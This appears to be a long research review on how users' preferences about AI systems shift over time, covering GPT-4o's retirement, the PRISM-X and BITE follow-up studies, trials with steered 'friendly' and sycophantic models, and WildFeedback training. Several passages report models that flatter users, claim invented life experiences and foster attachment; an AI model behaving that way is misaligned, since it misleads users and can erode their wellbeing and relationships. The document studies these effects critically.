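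OpenAI also had options between running GPT-4o indefinitely and removing it with two weeks' notice. Naito recommends keeping old and new models both available for a short period, and Lai suggests ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Caswell (2026) points out in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies rarely delete the models they retire. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and it kept Claude Opus 3 available to subscribers after retiring it. Some GPT-4o supporters now ask only that OpenAI preserve the model or release its weights so others can run it. Storing a copy costs OpenAI little and puts no user at risk, but releasing the weights would let people run the model without the protections OpenAI has added to ChatGPT.

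OpenAI could have gathered much of the missing evidence by staggering the retirement. It could have removed GPT-4o for a random half of the model's regular users in February and for the rest two months later, and asked both groups about their work, mood and contact with other people before and after the February removal. If the first group had still been getting less done than the second in April, they would have lost a useful tool. The case for keeping the model would have been much weaker if the first group had been upset for a week and then done as well as the second or better.

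## PRISM and BITE: asking the same people again

People argued over GPT-4o's removal without any record of what its users had wanted before they became attached to it. Two studies do have an earlier record for each person. *PRISM-X* asked people again after about 22 months how an AI should behave in general. BITE, a browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, asked its users again about one conversation after about two days. People's general wishes had mostly stayed the same, but their opinions of the conversations had often become worse.

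### Old descriptions, lightly edited

In 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries took part in PRISM. They described in a few sentences how an AI should behave, then talked to a selection of 21 language models and rated their answers. When 530 of them came back in September 2025, the share using AI daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and 76% used AI more often than before, while 4% used it less. Both daily figures cover the same 530 people, so the rise isn't due to newcomers.

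When the researchers showed people their 2023 descriptions, 92% still agreed with them. Everyone could then edit their description until it fitted, and 248 people (46.8%) changed something. Only 42 people had not agreed with their description, so at least 206 people edited one they had just agreed with.

Most edits were short. Among people who made one, the average was 121 characters, or about 20 words. But character counts are a poor measure of how much the meaning changed, since adding "not" takes fewer characters than correcting several typos. Some people only tidied their wording. Others added an exception to a rule, dropped a rule, or asked for better sources or stricter limits on harmful content. Many people therefore seem to have kept their general view while changing some details.

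A language model sorted the wishes in both versions into 20 topics. Only the wish for guidance tailored to the user became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people, an increase of about 40 people. The researchers do not name any topic that declined. The increase may partly reflect the timing, because participants had just compared four models and judged several times which one seemed personalised to them. Editing an old text may also hide declines, because people can add a new wish without removing one they no longer care much about.

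### Would people have written the same thing again?

Showing people their old answer encourages them to be consistent, because agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means admitting a change of mind and perhaps rewriting the text. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoided this by hiding people's earlier choices when they compared the same answers again. Researchers could measure this effect by asking a random half of participants to write a new description before seeing the old one.

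Some descriptions may also be so general that almost anyone would agree with them. Words such as "honest" and "unbiased" fit most people's idea of a good assistant. The researchers could have checked this by also showing each participant a stranger's description. If 85% had agreed with the stranger's description, the 92% would be weak evidence that individual preferences had lasted.

Attrition is less of a threat to the main result. The people who returned were somewhat older than the original group: 26% were 55 or over, compared with 20% in 2023. They may also have been more interested in AI, which the demographic figures can't show. But for agreement across all 1,500 people to fall below half, fewer than

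(750 − 488) / 970 ≈ 27%

of the 970 people who didn't return could still agree with their old descriptions. That would be an enormous difference from those who came back. The true figure for the whole group could well be 80% rather than 92%, but missing participants are unlikely to be hiding a general change of mind.

### Models trained on ratings from 2023

The researchers also tested whether models trained on the 2023 ratings would please the same people in 2025. They took a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained two copies of it to favour the answers people had rated higher. One copy learned from everyone's ratings pooled together. The other also learned a numerical code for each participant, which it processes before that person's request. Each code is a mixture of patterns shared by all participants:

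code = w₁ × pattern 1 + w₂ × pattern 2 + …

Training adjusts one set of patterns shared by everyone and a separate set of weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) for each person, so people with similar tastes should end up with similar weights.

Participants compared these two models with the original Llama and a version of Llama whose instructions included information about the participant. In each of four rounds, they typed one request, picked the best of four unlabelled answers, talked to all four models, and rated each model from 0 to 100.

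| Model | Picked after first answer | Rating compared with original |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Original with personal information | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on pooled ratings produced about three quarters of the gain, and the individual codes added only 1.5 points. The codes may have added little because people mostly like the same things in an answer, or because each person had given too few ratings, about 46 on average, for the model to learn much about them. Their individual tastes may also have changed since 2023. Nobody tested these models on the same people in 2023, so it's unknown whether the individual codes were more useful when they were new.

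Part of the gain came from longer answers. The trained models' first answers were on average 71 characters longer than those of the other two, and an extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being picked by 1.57. Adjusting for length left the model trained on pooled ratings with almost no advantage in the first round of choices, and the model with individual codes with a small one. Longer answers can be more useful, so this adjustment may also remove some real improvement. Still, a general preference for longer answers could last two years even if all of people's other preferences had changed.

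Adding an old description of a user to a model's instructions can do little to make the user like its answers more. Some participants rated a version given only their age, job and similar details, and their average rating was 52. Others used a version given a summary of their wishes and past conversations and rated it 59, about the same as the original model. So the descriptions that people still endorsed did not help this model please them. The researchers caution that these were small models with simple instructions, and that prompting probably works better with the strongest models. These versions also gave the shortest answers, which accounts for much of their low score.

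### Training on ratings also increased flattery

The trained models flattered people more and behaved more like a friend, for instance by claiming shared experiences. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The table shows how much training raised each trait's score, how many rating points were associated with each extra point of that score, and the product of the two.

| Trait | Rise after training | Rating points per extra point | Product |
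|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored answers | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Flattery | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Seeking a relationship | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products are only rough estimates of how much each trait contributed, because the researchers did not vary the traits separately. They suggest that people rewarded the trained models most for being more specific, and almost as much for flattery and friendliness combined.

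As with OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, people gave these ratings too early to know whether the flattery would mislead them or the friendliness would make them dependent. Asking again two years later doesn't solve this problem if both surveys measure only first reactions.

### Simulated users can't replace a second survey

Following up with hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to play the users instead. *PRISM-X* tested this unusually directly by giving GPT-4o each participant's background, values and 2023 description, then asking it to rank the same four models that person ranked.

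Across all participants, the simulated users ranked the models in almost the same order as the real ones, but they did much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32.3% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. Real people were not entirely consistent either, since they gave their highest score to the model they ranked first in only 68.8% of rounds. The model someone wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, so their behaviour wouldn't have been a good substitute for asking them.

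Simulated users can get the overall order of the models right while misjudging individuals because many of their errors cancel out. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the positions, so this bias didn't consistently favour any model, but it often produced the wrong answer for a particular person.

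The simulated users also praised the models far more than real participants did. They tended to choose safe subjects such as remote work, while real participants brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news. A test with simulated users could therefore miss how a model handles some of the subjects people care about most.

Newer models may imitate people better than GPT-4o, but a simulation based on a 2023 profile has no information about what happened to that person afterwards. If a developer used GPT-4o to simulate the first survey and a newer model to simulate the second, any difference in the answers could come from the change of model. Simulated users may help a developer choose which models to test on people, but they can't show whether those people have changed their minds.

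### A second rating when a related email arrives

Gebreegziabher and colleagues wanted ratings from people who had already had a chance to use an answer. Their Chrome extension, BITE, works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model checks whether a conversation is about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. If it is, BITE shows a pop-up where the user can rate the conversation on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness.

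BITE then waits for a related email. Someone who asked for travel advice might later open a hotel confirmation in Gmail. If the email has the same topic, BITE compares its words with those of the conversation:

similarity = different words found in both / different words found in either

If the result is above 0.5, a second pop-up shows the original conversation, summarises related activity and asks whether the user would now rate the conversation differently.

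This rule often misses the events it is meant to detect. Suppose a travel conversation contains 300 different words and the booking confirmation contains 80. Even if all 80 appear in the conversation, the similarity is only 80 / 300 ≈ 0.27. To trigger a follow-up, an email must contain more than half as many different words as the conversation, and most confirmations don't. A long newsletter about the same destination could trigger one even if the user had booked nothing. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that an email doesn't prove that someone took an action or that the AI influenced it. Asking users a few days later whether they have booked the trip might work better.

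### Consent to share browsing history

BITE also records the websites a person visits, the page titles, and the times of the visits, because these can show whether they checked an answer elsewhere. The record stays in their browser until the follow-up. BITE then asks the user to share relevant browsing from between the conversation and the email, and the user can refuse each time. This is better than asking for everything on the first day, when people can't know what they will later look up.

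Most participants were comfortable with this arrangement, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. The participants had volunteered for a study that involved tracking, so other people may be warier. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated how acceptable they found different ways of personalising an AI, from 0 to 100. Using their written preferences or ratings scored 74 on average, while methods that gathered information without asking scored 53. Using their full chat history scored about 64, and tracking their faces or eyes by camera scored about 36.

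BITE requires this separate permission only for browsing history. It also has to process conversations and emails to find related events. Participants agreed to this when they joined, but the people who emailed them did not. If users refuse to share browsing about health or relationships, the remaining data will mostly describe less sensitive decisions.

### Seventy-one follow-ups from eight people

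Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. It collected both ratings for 71 of the conversations, with the second rating coming an average of 44 hours after the first. The table shows how the ratings changed.

| Quality | Raised | Lowered | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
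| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

Four fifths of the changes in trust were downward. This was also the only statistically significant change, with a p-value of 0.045. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed.) But the researchers tested five qualities. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would give such a low value would be

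1 − 0.955⁵ ≈ 21%

The clarity result shows how small the study was. If 29 independent ratings had each been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of them all moving the same way would be about 1 in 270 million. But the published p-value is 0.068, which is what the usual approximate method gives for four people who all moved in the same direction. The researchers therefore probably averaged each person's ratings before running the test, in which case all 29 reductions came from four people.

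The scale may have made some changes more likely than others. A person who gives an answer 5 out of 5 can only repeat that rating or lower it. If most clarity ratings started at 5, ordinary inconsistency would produce reductions and no rises. Harmfulness ratings could have had the opposite problem if most started at 1. The wording may matter too, since asking whether someone would rate a conversation differently invites them to reconsider it. *PRISM-X* asked whether an old answer still applied, which invites people to agree. Gebreegziabher and colleagues could check for these effects by sending the same follow-up after two days for a random sample of conversations with no matching email.

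The interviews give better evidence that some people had learned something new. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then heard from a colleague that it had been repealed and confirmed this elsewhere. Another raised their ratings after reading several papers on the subject. A third said the repeated questions had made them notice how often the AI agreed with them, so the study seems to have made this person more critical. These cases show that delayed ratings can contain information that immediate ones lack, but not how often this happens or whether most people would trust AI answers less after two days.

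### A year with an AI planning tool

Some downsides of relying on AI take much longer than two days to appear. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of 42 staff in a North American hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster, and staff initially described the tool as a teammate or assistant. After a few months, some began to worry about losing their skills, including a senior doctor who said, "My intuition is rusting."

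The researchers also noticed that one specialist, who used to draft three or four plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's suggestion. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at working without the AI. A developer looking at usage logs would have seen quick approvals and steady use, and could easily have mistaken them for growing satisfaction.

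The study is weaker evidence about changing opinions than its length suggests. Ehsan and colleagues conducted 24 interviews in three rounds, but with about as many different people, so most of the later interviews were with new people. Staff also discussed their worries in workshops, where one person's account could influence another's. The researchers also changed the tool during the year by adding a display of who had altered a plan and why. The study is a good reason to ask about lost skills after several months, but it can't show how many people changed their minds about the tool.

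### Can wishes stay the same while opinions of answers change?

A person's opinion of an answer depends on what they want and on what they believe about the answer. Suppose someone's overall rating is 70% accuracy and 30% clarity, each scored from 1 to 5. They first give an answer 5 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, so its overall rating is

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7

If they then find out that the answer is wrong and lower its accuracy score to 1, the rating falls to 1.9, even though they value accuracy and clarity as much as before. The participant who repeated the outdated policy probably wanted correct information all along and learned that ChatGPT had not provided it.

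The most plausible reading of the two studies together is that broad preferences can stay stable while opinions of particular answers change. Neither study tests this directly, because *PRISM-X* didn't ask people to judge the old answers again and BITE didn't ask participants whether their broad preferences had changed. The PRISM researchers could do both with the answers they saved in 2023. If people still endorsed their descriptions but scored the old answers lower, the researchers could ask them whether they had found mistakes or now expected more.

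Broad wishes may last only because they are vague. There is some support for this, since the old descriptions did little to help a model please the people who wrote them. Two people who both want an AI to be "helpful but safe" may disagree about almost every difficult request.

People can also hold two stable wishes without having decided which matters more. The hospital staff may always have wanted both faster planning and sharp skills, and discovered only after months with the tool that gaining one could mean losing some of the other. Many psychologists think people often form preferences about such trade-offs only when they face the choice. If that was true of the staff, a survey on the first day could have recorded both wishes accurately, but not how much skill they would give up for speed.

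## Trials lasting days or weeks: first impressions and later preferences

*PRISM-X* and BITE recorded people's views at two dates, but neither could show whether using AI had caused the changes. Randomised trials can test this. If people assigned to one version of a system end up wanting something different from people assigned to another, the version they used is the likely cause.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of people who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, links sustained AI companionship with lower wellbeing. But the survey didn't assign people to use the service, and those who were already becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants (37%) answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected for this attrition statistically, but such corrections rest on assumptions about how the others would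 have answered.

### Turning a model's friendliness up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly chose how strongly each person's AI sought a relationship, whether the conversations were about personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier ones. A relationship-seeking AI joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user.

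The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies that each had a friendly reply and a detached one. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. They applied it to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model behaved as usual at 0, was friendliest at 1, and was cold and formal at −1.

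Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to stop following them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models following written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale. At settings slightly stronger than those in the trial, the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

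The vector also made the model more sycophantic. In a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Participants with a friendly model therefore probably also got more agreement and praise, and the trial can't separate the effects of these from the effect of friendliness.

### An early lead that shrank

After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the friendly models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the detached ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

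This looks like habituation to friendliness, but that was only half of what happened. Ratings of the friendly models fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the detached ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, the lead became

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points

Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people rating the detached models higher over time. Boredom with the study can't explain this, because it would have lowered both sets of ratings. One possible explanation is adaptation-level theory, which also fits the harsher voting on Chatbot Arena fairly well. A month with a friendly model would raise people's standard for friendliness and a month with a detached one would lower it, bringing the two sets of ratings closer together.

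By contrast, people rated the friendly and detached models about equally helpful throughout the month. Early ratings were therefore a good guide to how the two types would later compare on helpfulness, but they exaggerated how much more engaging people would find the friendly models.

Engagement peaked at a friendliness setting of λ = 0.5, and people liked the friendliest setting less. Kirk and colleagues suggest that large displays of emotion and invented life stories put people off.

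### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek or continue it). Liking and wanting usually occur together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was, and wanting mainly by separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Over the month, distress averaged 6 points higher with the friendly models. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all participants, and somewhat faster with the friendlier models. People's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with the friendlier models.

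Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it is misleading to describe it as a steady weekly increase. Every group faced the same ending, so the ending alone doesn't explain why distress rose faster with friendlier models, but that difference was small and only just statistically significant. People may have felt sadder about saying goodbye to a friendlier AI without having wanted it increasingly over the weeks. The researchers could have tested this by telling a random half of participants in week three that the trial would continue for another month.

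After four weeks in a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had used friendly models rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used detached ones, after adjusting for their intentions at the start. In the researchers' second trial, 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered questions roughly a month later. The model's friendliness made no clear difference to their intentions.

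The other measure was whether participants chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned them no extra money. In the four-week trial 44% said goodbye, and the published odds ratio of 2.02 implies that about 28% did in the single-session trial. People weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The goodbyes also don't fully support the idea that friendliness creates attachment, because on average people were about as likely to say goodbye to detached models as to friendly ones.

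The researchers fitted a trend to each person's ratings to see whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals. For 23% of people, liking fell while distress rose. Friendly models produced this pattern in about one more person in every 23 than detached models did. The difference was about one in 11 between people who discussed personal matters with a friendly model and people who discussed politics with a detached one.

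Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, calls such patterns addiction-like. That label is too strong for most of these people, because the classification used only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell slightly and who felt sad in the last week could count as showing signs of dependency. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with severe addiction continue despite serious harm, a pattern they did not find. They add that larger doses usually create more dependence, whereas their friendliest model created less than a moderately friendly one.

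### No measured gain in wellbeing

A growing wish to use a friendlier AI would be good news if the AI made people's lives better. The friendly models lifted people's mood slightly more than detached ones after each conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. Kirk and colleagues also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. The difference in emotional health between people with friendly and detached models was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, so friendliness had at most a tiny average effect over four weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

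These comparisons are between one AI conversation and another, so they don't show whether people would have been better off without any. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closer to answering that. It randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion AI or playing word games. It found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, but a trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

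### Personal conversations and the choice between AI and people

The month-long study in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* tested whether using AI changes whom people want to talk to. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a human, so the shares choosing each add up to more than 100%.

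| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 → day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Daily use alone doesn't seem to have changed people's preferences, because those who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed theirs. Among people who discussed personal topics, preference for AI rose by 12.8 points more than in the impersonal group, and preference for humans fell by 8.8 points more. Most people in every group would still choose a human.

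The open-ended conversations were the closest to ordinary use. Only about 10% of them were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet the preference for AI rose almost as much. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support from AI usually begins when someone asks for help with a routine task and mentions something personal along the way. The open-ended group's preference for humans also fell, but not clearly more than the impersonal group's did.

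The groups already differed on the first day, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the impersonal group would have chosen AI. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap between groups of about 330. Dropouts and exclusions may have made the groups unequal, since 2,539 people enrolled and the researchers analysed only 981. The researchers adjusted for initial preferences, and a group that starts unusually high would normally drift back down, so the imbalance probably didn't cause the rise, but it does make the size of the effect less certain.

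*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same trial, found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, dependence or problematic use. The heaviest users fared worst, but they had chosen how much to use ChatGPT, so their loneliness could have caused the heavy use. A month of personal conversations changed whom people said they would turn to, with no measured change in their loneliness.

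### Support that people chose and support that they didn't

The shorter experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* help explain how such a preference could form. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant they didn't know. Regardless of their choice, the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The researchers used GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next, and analysed 944 people in total.

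People who chose to talk to an AI, and did, rated their conversation higher than people who talked to a stranger. People who wanted a human but got an AI found it no more empathetic or enjoyable than a human, though they were somewhat more satisfied. The AI's replies don't explain the difference between these groups, since a language model judged them equally empathetic in both. This doesn't prove that having a choice improves the experience, because people who chose AI already considered it much less judgmental than a stranger, while those who chose a human saw no such difference.

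Afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. It would be natural to conclude that the AI had won people over. But the published group sizes show how many had chosen AI before the conversation:

| Talked to | Chose AI before | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

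Most of the gap came from people becoming more willing to talk to a human after they had talked to one. They also found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected. The wording of the question changed slightly between the two dates, and there was no comparison group without a conversation, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each partner contributed. The results suggest that a preference for AI partly reflects a lack of recent good conversations with people, and that one such conversation can weaken it.

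### Repeated use and personalisation

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people grow closer to an AI that knows them, as companies often expect. The 992 participants talked to an AI about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. For one randomly assigned group, the AI remembered earlier conversations; for another, it had a summary of a long survey about the user; and for a third, it had no personal information.

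In all three groups, people rated the AI as closer to them, more competent and more useful as the days passed. On a seven-step scale of pictures showing two increasingly overlapping circles, closeness rose by 0.15 steps a session, or about 0.6 steps from the first day to the fifth. Personalisation did not clearly affect this rise, even though people could tell that the personalised versions knew more about them. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had little effect. In their trial, people rated a friendly AI as more personalised even when it had no memory.

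In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people using the personalised versions initially said they were less likely to follow the AI's advice. The memory group showed this reluctance on the first day, before its AI had anything to remember, so the reluctance probably came from the instructions to personalise. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the AI that had memory, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. By the end of the trial, the group whose AI had the survey was more comfortable asking experts for advice than the group without personalisation.

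The evidence that repeated use caused the rise in closeness is weaker than the evidence about personalisation. People were randomly assigned to a version, but everyone had five sessions, so there was no group with less exposure to compare them with. The list of topics also starts with what makes a healthy relationship and ends with planning a difficult conversation. If everyone followed that order, people may have felt closer to the AI partly because the topics became more serious.

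### Why feelings grew in some trials and faded in others

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourth trial, which varied how much an AI agreed with people. American participants discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no AI as part of the study. The four trials differ in so many ways that their results can't simply be placed on one timeline.

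| Trial | People | Duration | Model | Conversations | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Llama 3.1 | Personal matters or UK policy | Engagement, distress at stopping |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | 981 | 28 days | GPT-4o | Personal, impersonal or open-ended | Choice of AI or humans |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Not named | Relationship advice | Closeness, usefulness, disclosure |
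| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | GPT-4o | Personal dilemmas | Feeling understood, choice of adviser |

People felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but more understood in Ibrahim and colleagues', especially by the sycophantic version. The difference may come from the models or the questions. One team asked weekly and combined feeling understood with feeling connected, while the other asked about feeling understood after each session. People may also tire of an AI that acts like a friend sooner than of one that agrees with them, but the steering vector increased both kinds of behaviour, so comparing these two trials can't test this. The five-day trial may have covered only an early period when people were still learning what the AI could do, and closeness might have levelled off or fallen later.

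The trials agree more about what people intend to do next. Discussing personal matters with either Llama or GPT-4o made people more likely to say they would turn to AI. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people with the sycophantic AI were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This effect appeared early in the three weeks and persisted. These participants also reported less satisfaction with their social lives than those with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent about as much time with other people.

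### Paid use, older models and questionnaires

All these participants followed a schedule they hadn't chosen. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses, and 91% of people who started their conversations reached the final session. This high retention rate limits bias from attrition, but people also kept talking to an AI they might otherwise have abandoned. In ordinary use, someone who tired of a friendly chatbot could take a week off and enjoy it again afterward. Others would use it for hours a day, far more than the trial allowed. The size of the fading effect could therefore be quite different outside the trial.

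GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now old models, and current systems may hold people's interest for longer. Newer models seem less likely to remove the effect of friendliness. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of about 0.3, not far from the 0.5 at which engagement and attachment peaked. If the trend has continued, later models could be closer to that peak or past it.

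Self-reports are a harder problem because a person who has spent a month discussing personal problems with ChatGPT may tick "chatbot" on the final survey simply because it comes to mind, or because they think the researchers expect it. Random assignment doesn't solve this, since being assigned personal topics could itself suggest what the researchers expect. The goodbye task is one of the few measures that doesn't rely on self-report, but it covers only a few minutes of politeness or attachment at the end of a study. Researchers could learn more by giving everyone free access afterwards and counting who still used the AI for personal conversations three months later.

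Short trials may also end before serious problems appear. In one five-week trial, people assigned to use AI for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it but didn't report more dependency. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned 114 participants a year later. Those who had expressed stronger motives for using AI at the end of the trial, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more difficulty controlling their use, especially if they had come to use it to manage their feelings. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so they can't show that it had grown or that the trial contributed to it.

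### Which preference should guide design?

Suppose a developer is choosing between a friendly model and a plainer, more accurate one, and considers the extra accuracy worth 6 points of engagement. With results like those of Kirk and colleagues, the developer would choose the friendly model after a one-session test, where it leads by 11 points, but the plainer one after a month, when the lead has shrunk to 4. Preference fine-tuning usually relies on single-session judgments, as it did with the PRISM ratings.

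The first preference has the advantage of coming from a person the system has not yet influenced, so the developer can't have manufactured it. But that person knows very little about living with the system. Later judgments of engagement are better informed, and they should usually count for more for a product that people will use for months.

A later wish to keep using an AI is less trustworthy, because it can grow without any benefit to the user. A company that trained its models to maximise people's sadness at leaving, or their intention to return, would reward attachment like that of GPT-4o's defenders, whether or not the attachment was good for them. Kirk and Summerfield, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that developers should balance people's immediate wellbeing against their long-term autonomy and their relationships with other people. To do that,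 developers would need to measure how people are doing outside the conversation, which neither first nor later ratings of the AI capture.

Letting users pick their own style returns the decision to a first impression. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles won't be enough to protect users. One could reasonably object that adults may prefer a sympathetic listener to a useful adviser, and that a drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction is too small to justify overruling them. The case for intervening would be stronger if the drop grew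 over a year of use, which nobody has tested.

Developers could test how much a later preference depends on mere exposure by having people use a friendly style and a plain style for a month each, with a random half starting with the friendly one. If most people in both halves chose the same style at the end, developers would have good reason to follow that preference, since it would be based on experience of both styles. If most people in each half chose the style they had used last, the preference would be largely a product of recent use, and developers would have to decide on other grounds, such as accuracy and users' wellbeing.

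## Cursor and WildFeedback: training models on users' reactions

Developers can use the reactions they observe after release to train the next version of a system. Researchers from Microsoft and several universities turned complaints in WildChat conversations into a training dataset called WildFeedback. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrained its models on programmers' responses to them and released new versions several times a day. Both methods provide more recent information than ratings gathered before release, but they let a model influence the people who provide its next training data.

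### From a complaint to a training pair

Users rarely rate answers, but they often object in their next message. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. GPT-4 found satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise the answer, in 13,582. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels for satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) and less well for dissatisfaction (0.50).

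Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain, gets six paragraphs and replies, "Just tell me what to use." GPT-4 summarises the complaint as a preference for short, direct answers. In the training example, the prompt is the conversation up to and including the original question, and the six paragraphs are the worse answer. GPT-4 writes the better answer, following that preference and an instruction to be safe. WildFeedback built 20,281 training examples this way.

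A complaint is good evidence that the first answer disappointed the user, but GPT-4 has to infer what would have pleased them, and the user never sees the better answer. The users who give feedback are also unusual among WildChat's users, and most of them are dissatisfied.

Shi and colleagues first trained three small models to imitate the better answers. They then trained the models further with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of requests for which GPT-4 wrote two answers and picked the better one. The table shows how often each model's answers beat reference answers on AlpacaEval, a standard test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, after adjusting for answer length.

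| Model | Before training | WildFeedback | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% |

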